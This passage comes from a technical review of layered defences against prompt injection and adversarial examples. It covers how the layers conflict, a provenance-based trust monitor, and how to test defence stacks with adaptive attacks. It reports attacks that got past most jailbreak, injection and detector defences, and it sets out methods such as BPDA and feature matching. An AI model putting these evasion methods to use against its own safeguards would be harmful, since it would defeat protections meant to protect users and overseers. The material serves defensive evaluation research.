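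To repair the four-layer stack, Chen and colleagues recorded where each piece of cleaned text had come from, so that later steps could still use it. They did not change the order of the layers or how each layer decided what to allow or block. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 5.0% to 35.0%, and completion under attack rose from 7.1% to 34.6%. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, but the researchers did not repeat the tailored attacks on the repaired stack.

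Their full results suggest a simpler remedy, which is to remove CommandSans. With the other three layers and no repair, the agent finished 57.5% of harmless tasks, and one of 240 fixed attacks succeeded. Removing the layer therefore made the agent more useful than repairing the connection between layers did, with almost no measured loss of security.

CommandSans also harmed the light pair of delimiters and tool filter. Adding it lowered task completion from 77.5% to 50.0% and raised successful attacks from one to eight out of 240, because CommandSans deleted the delimiters along with the suspicious text. When Chen and colleagues restored the delimiters after cleaning, no attack succeeded, but completion rose only to 52.5%.

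They distilled their repairs into 11 rules, such as keeping the user's original request available wherever the system makes a decision, and protecting IDs from rewriting. They then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repair six two-layer stacks that had not been used to write the rules. The original stacks completed 66.7% of harmless tasks. Repairs based only on the source code raised this to 85.4%, and repairs guided by the rules to 100%. Without the rules, Codex also damaged a stack that had been working perfectly, cutting its completion rate to 71.4%. Each stack was tested on only eight harmless tasks, and no attack had succeeded even before the repairs, so the experiment measures usefulness and provides little evidence about security.

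### A trained model that could not do the tasks

All 13 defences leave the model's weights alone. Chen and colleagues also tried Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, in its version with eight billion parameters:

| Model | Harmless tasks finished | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B with the tool filter | 5.0% | 0.0% |

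The ordinary model was already immune to the attacks because it could hardly use the tools. In one run, a user told it to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions, and it announced a plausible rent increase without a single successful tool call. Chen and colleagues left these models out of their main comparison and note that a larger version of Meta-SecAlign reportedly does better. Their study therefore can't show whether runtime layers help or hinder a model trained against injections.

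The other reference defences restructure how the agent runs. No attack succeeded against two of them, CaMeL and MELON, but CaMeL finished only 30.0% of harmless tasks and MELON 50.0%. Neither made any state-changing call under attack, so some of their apparent security may also come from not completing tasks.

### Conflicts that involve adversarial training

Nobody can test thousands of ordered stacks, so a way to predict conflicts would be valuable. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) looked for conflicts between defences with different purposes. They define two mechanisms as conflicting if combining them reduces the effectiveness of either one by more than a set amount, or lowers the model's accuracy by more than ten points.

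They combined adversarial training with three ways to prove that someone has copied a model or its training data:

- **A backdoor watermark** trains the model to give secret labels to 100 unrelated images. The watermark survived adversarial training, but robust accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10 and from 69% to 51% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.
- **Radioactive data** hides slight marks in some of the training images, which leave a measurable trace in any model trained on them. Robust accuracy held up, but the trace on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.202 to 0.003, too weak to prove anything.
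- **Dataset inference** compares how models treat the owner's training images and needs no change to the model. It did not conflict with adversarial training, although it sometimes accused models trained independently on similar data.

The radioactive marks resemble the perturbations that adversarial training adds to every training image, which explains why the trace vanished. The watermark result is harder to explain. Szyller and Asokan suggest that the randomly labelled images make it easier to push ordinary images into a wrong class.

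The size of the watermark's effect is also uncertain, because Szyller and Asokan's attack was probably weak. Their small network's robust accuracy of 82% at a budget of 10/255 would beat the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, even though the attacks there have a smaller budget.

They tried weaker settings, but these either failed to remove the conflicts or lost much of the protection. They also tried applying adversarial training only to the ordinary images, not to the watermark. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 69% but did not improve it on Fashion-MNIST.

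### A rule for predicting conflicts

The simplest rule for combining defences is to apply them at different stages, before, during or after training. Watermarks and adversarial training break it, since they act at different stages and can still conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a better rule, called Def\Con, with four steps:

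1. Check whether the two defences act at the same stage.
2. If they do, predict a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or all the training data, because it may overwrite the earlier one.
3. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness in the model. If it doesn't, predict no conflict.
4. If it does, predict a conflict when the later defence removes that weakness.

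For example, a backdoor watermark relies on the model's ability to learn backdoors. Fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors, so under the rule, the watermark and the fine-tuning should conflict.

Duddu and colleagues tested the rule on eight pairs from earlier work and on 30 new pairs, using two image datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of compatible pairs the rule gets right and the share of conflicting pairs it gets right:

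| Pairs | Correct predictions | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of the stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from earlier work | 7 | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new | 27 | 81% | 36% |

Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the conflicts that the rule had missed, which raised its score on the new pairs to 86%.

The new pairs are the better test, because Duddu and colleagues had refined the rule using earlier work. Of those 30 pairs, 22 were compatible, so always predicting "no conflict" would have been right 22 times. The rule found five of the eight conflicts, and all five paired a watermark with a defence that removes backdoors. It may be much less reliable for other kinds of conflict.

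One of the conflicts it missed was between adversarial training and pruning, which deletes some of a network's parameters to remove backdoors. Pruning lowered robust accuracy from 76.6% to 46.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37.4% to zero on a collection of face photographs. Changing the settings did not fix this. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some of the parameters that store backdoors also provide robustness.

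They did not consider input defences robust, so they excluded them from the tests and never tried one in front of an adversarially trained model. Applying the rule to that combination would predict no conflict, because the two act at different stages and adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness. The purifiers that weakened robust classifiers in Zhou's experiments show that this prediction can be badly wrong.

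The rule tests whether a later defence destroys what an earlier one relies on. In the agent stacks, most of the damage came from an early layer destroying information that a later layer or tool needed. Designers could look for this by listing what each layer reads and changes, which is roughly what Chen's rules require. The rule also predicts only whether each defence will keep working, not whether the model will remain useful.

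### A proved boundary beside a measured defence

Another approach is to design one layer so that the others can't affect it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, gives each source of text a fixed trust level. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A monitor written in ordinary code, with no language model in it, decides which operation to run and whether the system may act. Writing r for the trust level, its main rules are

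$$r(v)=\min_i r(x_i),\qquad \text{act only if } r(c)\ge\tau$$

Here v is anything derived from the inputs x_i, c is the inputs that control an action, and τ is a threshold. If the levels run from 4 for the operator down to 1 for web pages, a decision based on both the user's request and a web page has level 1. With a threshold of 3, that decision can't trigger an action, however persuasive the page is.

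Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 input configurations up to a certain depth and found none in which a low-trust source could change the operation or trigger an action. Because combining inputs can never raise the trust level, the proof extends to any depth. It holds even if the model follows every injected command or its supplier has tampered with it, because the monitor bases its decisions on where text came from, not on what the model writes.

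The proof does not cover the text of the answer, which a separate defence protects. This defence uses the model itself to strip commands from low-trust text, then labels each block with its source. With an unmodified Gemma 4 model, it raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Against attackers who adapted to it, the share was 87% (26 of 30 scenarios). With the defence in place, the system failed only one more of 30 ordinary tasks. One successful attack made the system answer with a haiku when the operator had asked for a summary.

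A failure of this text defence doesn't make the monitor more likely to fail, so the two avoid the correlated failures that weaken other stacks. But the monitor doesn't back up the text defence. If an attacker tries to distort a summary, only the measured text defence can prevent it, and a person may still act on the distorted summary. The proof also assumes that the operator, the monitor, the part that carries out actions and whoever labels the sources are all trustworthy. A web page wrongly labelled as the operator's instructions would have the operator's authority.

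Shkolnikov measured quality on text tasks but did not test how much work an agent could finish under the monitor. CaMeL, which also has a proof covering tool calls, finished only 30.0% of harmless tasks in Chen's tests. Some legitimate tasks, such as the request to follow a landlord's notice, need a low-trust source to influence an action, and a strict monitor may have to block them.

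## How to test a layered defence

Random testing can't show that a system is secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may find one by searching for it. Testers therefore have to attack a layered defence as hard as they can, and the best result they can hope for is that every attack fails.

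Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for testing defences, based on evaluations that had gone wrong. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence can satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defences, including Mądry's adversarial training, fail to satisfy them all. Later work has extended their advice to test-time defences and language models, and most of it also applies to layered defences.

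### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The tester starts by writing a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can prove the designers wrong, because they can always reply that an attack broke some unstated rule. Attacks must also stay within the threat model to refute the designers' claim. If they claim robustness only to perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, a larger perturbation that works is worth knowing about but doesn't refute them. For a stack with a detector, the threat model also has to define whether forcing a rejection counts as a success for the attacker.

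Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883. Designers may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. New random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed JPEG quality setting doesn't, because an attacker has only about a hundred values to try.

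The threat model should also list what the attacker sees after each attempt, such as the final answer, a detector's confidence score or the name of the layer that blocked the attack. Knowledge of the design can matter as much as this feedback. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, relies on a hidden second run of the agent. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

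Any limit on an attacker's computing power needs a good reason. Carlini and colleagues can think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues add that if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break a defence in a day, the defence isn't secure in the way encryption is.

### Measuring the parts and the whole

Suppose a system has n protective parts, including adversarial training. The tester measures the model with no protection, with each part alone, with each part removed in turn, and with everything in place. For three or more parts, this makes 2n + 2 configurations, which cover all eight possible combinations of three parts but only 16 of the 128 combinations of seven.

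The adversarially trained model alone is the baseline the stack has to beat. Testing each part alone exposes layers that block nothing, and removing a part shows how much it adds to the rest. Removing a dominant layer also makes the others easier to judge, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with the guard model in their seven-layer stack. Only a test of the full stack shows how the parts interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that the same seven layers in a different order make a different system, so a tester should use the order users will get.

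Designers often add supporting changes to offset the side effects of a defence. As a further control, Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the protective parts, keeping the supporting changes and attacking what is left. If the attack still fails, the supporting changes are probably interfering with it, so its failure against the full defence is weak evidence of security.

### Attacking the full stack

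By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with an adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they picked that year. They contacted every defence's designers, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes how thirteen defences were broken with attacks simpler than the ones their designers had used. The researchers began with ordinary gradient descent through the whole system, including any preprocessing, and added complexity only when that failed, because the failure of a simple attack is easier to diagnose. In complicated defences, they often found that only one or two parts mattered, and they concentrated on those. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, so they conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks.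 A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore a starting point for testing a stack, which also needs an attack written for it.

Tramèr and colleagues also found many attacks that failed because they maximised the wrong quantity. A good loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Take a detector that rejects an image when its score D is above zero, and an attacker who maximises L − D, where L is the classifier's loss. Suppose the attacker can reach two images:

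| Image | L | D | L − D | L − max(D, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, just passes the detector | 3.0 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Correct label, passes easily | 0.5 | −4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Even a perfect optimiser would return the second image, so the attack would fail although a successful image exists. Replacing D with max(D, 0) fixes this, because the attacker then gains nothing by passing the detector by more than necessary. An attacker can also get past a detector by choosing a natural image from a different class and altering the attacked image until its features inside the network match those of the natural image. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors.

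Croce and colleagues extended the 2019 checklist to defences that run an optimisation on each input. They recommend trying several approximations of the gradient in BPDA before concluding that an attack has failed. For example, to attack online purification, which changes an image in several steps, they averaged the gradients at the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final image, so that the attack would push all of these images towards a wrong label. A 20-step attack with BPDA reduced the accuracy of closed-loop control to 9.5%, although its designers had argued that adaptive attacks on it were infeasible.

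If the stack includes adversarial training, that training needs to use a strong attack on the stack. Tramèr and colleagues blame weak training attacks for the many combinations that were less robust than adversarial training alone. One of their examples is ME-Net, the purifier that rebuilds an image from part of its pixels. Carlini and colleagues add that testing only with the training attack probably overestimates robustness, because the model has adapted to that attack.

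Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) likewise say that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the guidance from the US standards agency NIST, they acknowledge that this is often difficult and slow, which leads to less rigorous tests. Outsiders can help if the designers release their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences of 2018 as attacking them.

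### People as well as programs

Automated attacks are less reliable against language models than against image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues therefore used people as well as programs to attack 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences used special prompts, training on attacks, separate filters, or checks that depend on a secret. The automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or a genetic search. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition.

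Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks, although most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

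The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of scenarios, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because there were many of them and only one program, but anyone relying on the program alone would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers full details of every defence in the system.

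They attacked each defence mainly on its own, so their results don't measure how much a second layer adds. They do report that their attacks got past several guardrails combined, and they doubt that adding more filters solves the underlying problem. They still see value in filters, which are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Replaying attacks and combining the results

A tester should also replay attacks found on the base model against the full stack, because they can succeed where a direct attack fails. Croce and colleagues advise keeping the altered image with the highest loss even if it did not fool the base model, since it may still fool the stack. They also suggest reusing attacks from other robust models, such as those on RobustBench. Every smaller configuration of the stack is another source of attacks. Replaying the stack's attacks on the base model can show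 that the baseline test was too weak.

An input then counts as broken if any attack broke it. With N inputs, and with c equal to 1 if the system handles an attacked input correctly and 0 if it doesn't, the robust accuracy to report is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a}\; c\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

where a(x_i) is the altered input that attack a produces from x_i. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another breaks images 4 to 8. Scored separately, the attacks leave 60% and 50% accuracy. Together they break eight images, so the system's robust accuracy is at most 20%. Carlini and colleagues say that the gap is often small in practice, but reporting results per input also prevents a designer from comparing one defence's score under a weak attack with another's under a strong one.

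If a defence has random layers, counting an input as broken after a single failure can make the defence look weaker than it is. Any input may fail on an unlucky draw, and with enough attempts nearly all will. The tester should first select the strongest adversarial version of each input, then score it on new random draws, and state whether an input counts as broken after one failure or only if it fails on most draws.

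### Reporting the costs

The same report should give accuracy or task completion on clean inputs, false refusals and running time. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and mistakes under attack do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable. For a system that rejects inputs, they recommend a curve showing how the results change with the rejection threshold.

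A threshold chosen on one kind of harmless input may not suit another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned a detector, which reads the model's activations, so that it blocked about 1% of a general collection of instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their jailbreak benchmark. Testers therefore need to measure the false-refusal rate on the kind of traffic the system will receive.

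Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on accuracy and robustness together. If one stack is more robust but less accurate than another, the choice between them depends on what the user needs.

### Signs that the attack is too weak

Some results can't be right if the attack is working properly:

| Result | Why it is a warning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or more random draws still lower the score | The search had not finished | Keep doubling until the score settles |
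| The score rises with a larger budget | The attacker could have reused the smaller perturbation | Start from the successful smaller perturbations |
| The score never reaches zero, whatever the budget | An unlimited attacker can swap in a picture of something else | Check the loss and the gradients |
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Extra steps should help | Try smaller steps and plot the loss |
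| A replayed attack beats the direct one | The direct attacker could have used the same input | Look for masked gradients |
| A query attack or random guessing beats a gradient attack | The gradients should give the attacker extra help | Improve the BPDA or EoT approximation |

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to half its range can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. But a detector might reject a grey image, so tests of a stack with a detector should also replace the image completely with one that the stack accepts.

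The number of steps or queries an attack needs depends on its type. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, Carlini and colleagues find that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They consider more than 100,000 queries normal for a black-box attack.

Several designers published signs that their attacks were too weak but didn't act on them. In the original tests of online purification, a one-step attack was often stronger than PGD, a multi-step attack. Anti-Adversary's designers reported 86.0% accuracy under label-only attacks both with and without the defence, compared with 88.0% on clean images. Those attacks barely affected the undefended classifier, so they couldn't show whether the defence helped. Croce and colleagues later lowered both scores to 66.6% using 10,000 queries per image.

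A new attack needs to be tested before it is used to evaluate a layered defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a defence that other researchers have already broken, or on one that the tester has deliberately made weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the layered defence is not evidence of robustness.

### Random seeds, repeated runs and graders

A random seed determines the random numbers a program uses. Fixing it makes a random defence predictable, which helps testers find faults in an attack. If the attack fails even when the tester knows every random choice in advance, randomness can't be the reason. Once the attack works, the tester can restore the randomness and measure how much it helps. When Croce and colleagues did this with the natural-supervision defence, accuracy was 56.4% with a fixed seed and 58.4% with randomness, so the randomness contributed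 little.

The tester needs independent seeds to measure how much results vary. In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed let searches against different layers share random numbers. If two layers block nothing and change nothing, the searches against them are identical, so the layers appear to fail together because of the test's design. They corrected this by giving every search its own seed.

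A language model can respond differently to the same prompt even when its settings remove random sampling. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts twice to the same systems, with the models set to always output the most probable next word or word fragment, and 6.3% of the responses changed. Processing prompts in different batches slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change the output when two candidates are almost tied.

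The researchers ran every main search three times, and twice the third run changed the conclusion suggested by the first two. They warn against testing each run separately and reporting the most impressive result, because with three runs this roughly triples the chance of a false positive. They pooled the runs into one test instead.

Graders need checking because they are usually language models, and an attack can fool them. Nasr and colleagues inspected all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. Alotaibi and Ahmed never used their main grader during the search, so the attack could not adapt to it. This grader declined to judge a few responses, which came mostly from successful attacks. Counting these as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences.

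### Attackers with less knowledge

Few deployed systems face an attacker who knows every weight and threshold. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, including with masks, deepfakes and photographs of other people. A layer that stops attacks like these is useful even if an expert could get past it.

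Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had once tested such an attacker, but only to show that some defences failed even then, and they later regretted not making this clear. Carlini and colleagues are right that this kind of test can't support a claim of robustness. But they also accept that a test should suit its purpose, so a spam filter facing outsiders needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

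Official guidance increasingly focuses on realistic attackers. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. They then list their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or review the evidence. A template released with the institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* turns the advice into questions for developers.

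*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by the AI Security Institute and its partners, describes how to link these tests to risk. Red-teamers estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to get past the safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into a model of how much the safeguards would reduce real misuse, then updates it after release, for instance with results from a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks.

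The institute says that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes testing them separately and combining the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed got over-optimistic predictions from separate parts, which is a reason for caution. The developer should at least check the combined estimate with some attacks on the complete system.

The March 2025 edition of NIST's advice, by Vassilev and colleagues, was still current in early December 2026, with only minor corrections. They expect adversarial testing to deter some attackers by making success too difficult, but warn that organisations facing serious risks may also need other precautions.

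Testers should report the effort a realistic attacker needs on its own line, and never average it with worst-case robust accuracy. They should state the attacker's access, feedback and limit on attempts, the share of targets successfully attacked within that limit, and the effort required. They should also date the result and give a separate figure for repeating a known attack, because an attack that took weeks to find may take only seconds to repeat.

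### A worked plan

Suppose a system compresses each CIFAR-10 image with JPEG, passes it through a detector and then gives it to an adversarially trained classifier. A complete test could look like this:

| Step | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Knows every weight, the JPEG quality and the detector's threshold; may change each pixel value by up to 8/255; wins if the system accepts a wrong label |
| Configurations | All eight combinations of JPEG, detector and adversarial training |
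| Direct attack | 500 PGD steps from each of ten random starts; BPDA for the JPEG rounding and exact gradients elsewhere; several weights for the detector's score |
| Replayed attacks | The highest-loss images from the bare classifier and every smaller configuration |
| Label-only attack | RayS, with 10,000 queries per image |
| Checks | 1,000 steps, new seeds, and larger budgets up to replacing the whole image |
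| Costs | Clean accuracy, false alarms at several thresholds, and time per image |
| Limited attacker | Sees only the final label or "rejected", with 1,000 queries per image |

The results below are invented, and are given as percentages of 1,000 test images. "Replayed" means an attack made against the bare classifier in that row, and "strongest" counts an image as broken if any attack broke it. Rejecting a clean image always counts as an error, but in the first four columns of figures, rejecting an attacked image counts as a success for the defender.

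| Configuration | Clean | Replayed | Direct | Strongest | Strongest, every rejection an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG, ordinary classifier | 91.0 | 52.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Detector, ordinary classifier | 90.5 | 71.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| JPEG, detector, ordinary classifier | 87.0 | 78.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Robust classifier | 88.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
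| JPEG, robust classifier | 85.5 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Detector, robust classifier | 84.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| Full stack | 81.5 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 |

The 70% accuracy in this table was measured under an attack that did not try to get past JPEG or the detector. It would therefore be false to claim that these two layers raise a robust classifier's accuracy under attack from 52% to 70%. A claim that all three defences together raise accuracy from 0% to 70% has the same problem and also uses the wrong baseline, because the 0% is for an ordinary classifier.

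The correct claim is much weaker, because under the strongest attacks found, adding both layers to the robust classifier raised its robust accuracy only from 52.0% to 54.0%, even if rejecting an attacked image doesn't count as an error. If every rejection counts as an error, robust accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.5% under either way of scoring rejections.

Even the gain of two points is uncertain. Suppose 60 images survived only with the added layers and 40 survived only without them. If the layers made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The tester would need more images to be confident of any gain.

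Removing one part at a time shows where the protection comes from. Without adversarial training, the full stack's score falls from 54.0% to 8.0%, and without the detector it falls to 49.5%. Without JPEG, the score rises to 55.5% and clean accuracy rises by 2.5 points. The gain from removing JPEG could be due to chance, but the table shows no benefit from keeping it.

The full stack's strongest score is two points below its direct score, so other attacks broke 20 images that the direct attack missed. The tester should restart the direct attack from those 20 altered images and see whether it breaks more images. If doubling the number of attack steps then lowered the score from 54% to 51%, the apparent gain over the robust classifier would disappear.

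The limited attacker, who sees only the final answer, has a separate entry, also with invented figures. Within 1,000 queries per image, this attacker turned a correct answer into an accepted wrong one on 31% of images with the robust classifier alone, 13% with the detector added and 12% with the full stack. The added layers, mainly the detector, tripled the number of queries needed to break 10% of the images, from 300 per image against the classifier alone to 900 against the full stack. An attacker who obtained the weights of all three parts could still lower the full stack's accuracy from 81.5% to 54.0%.
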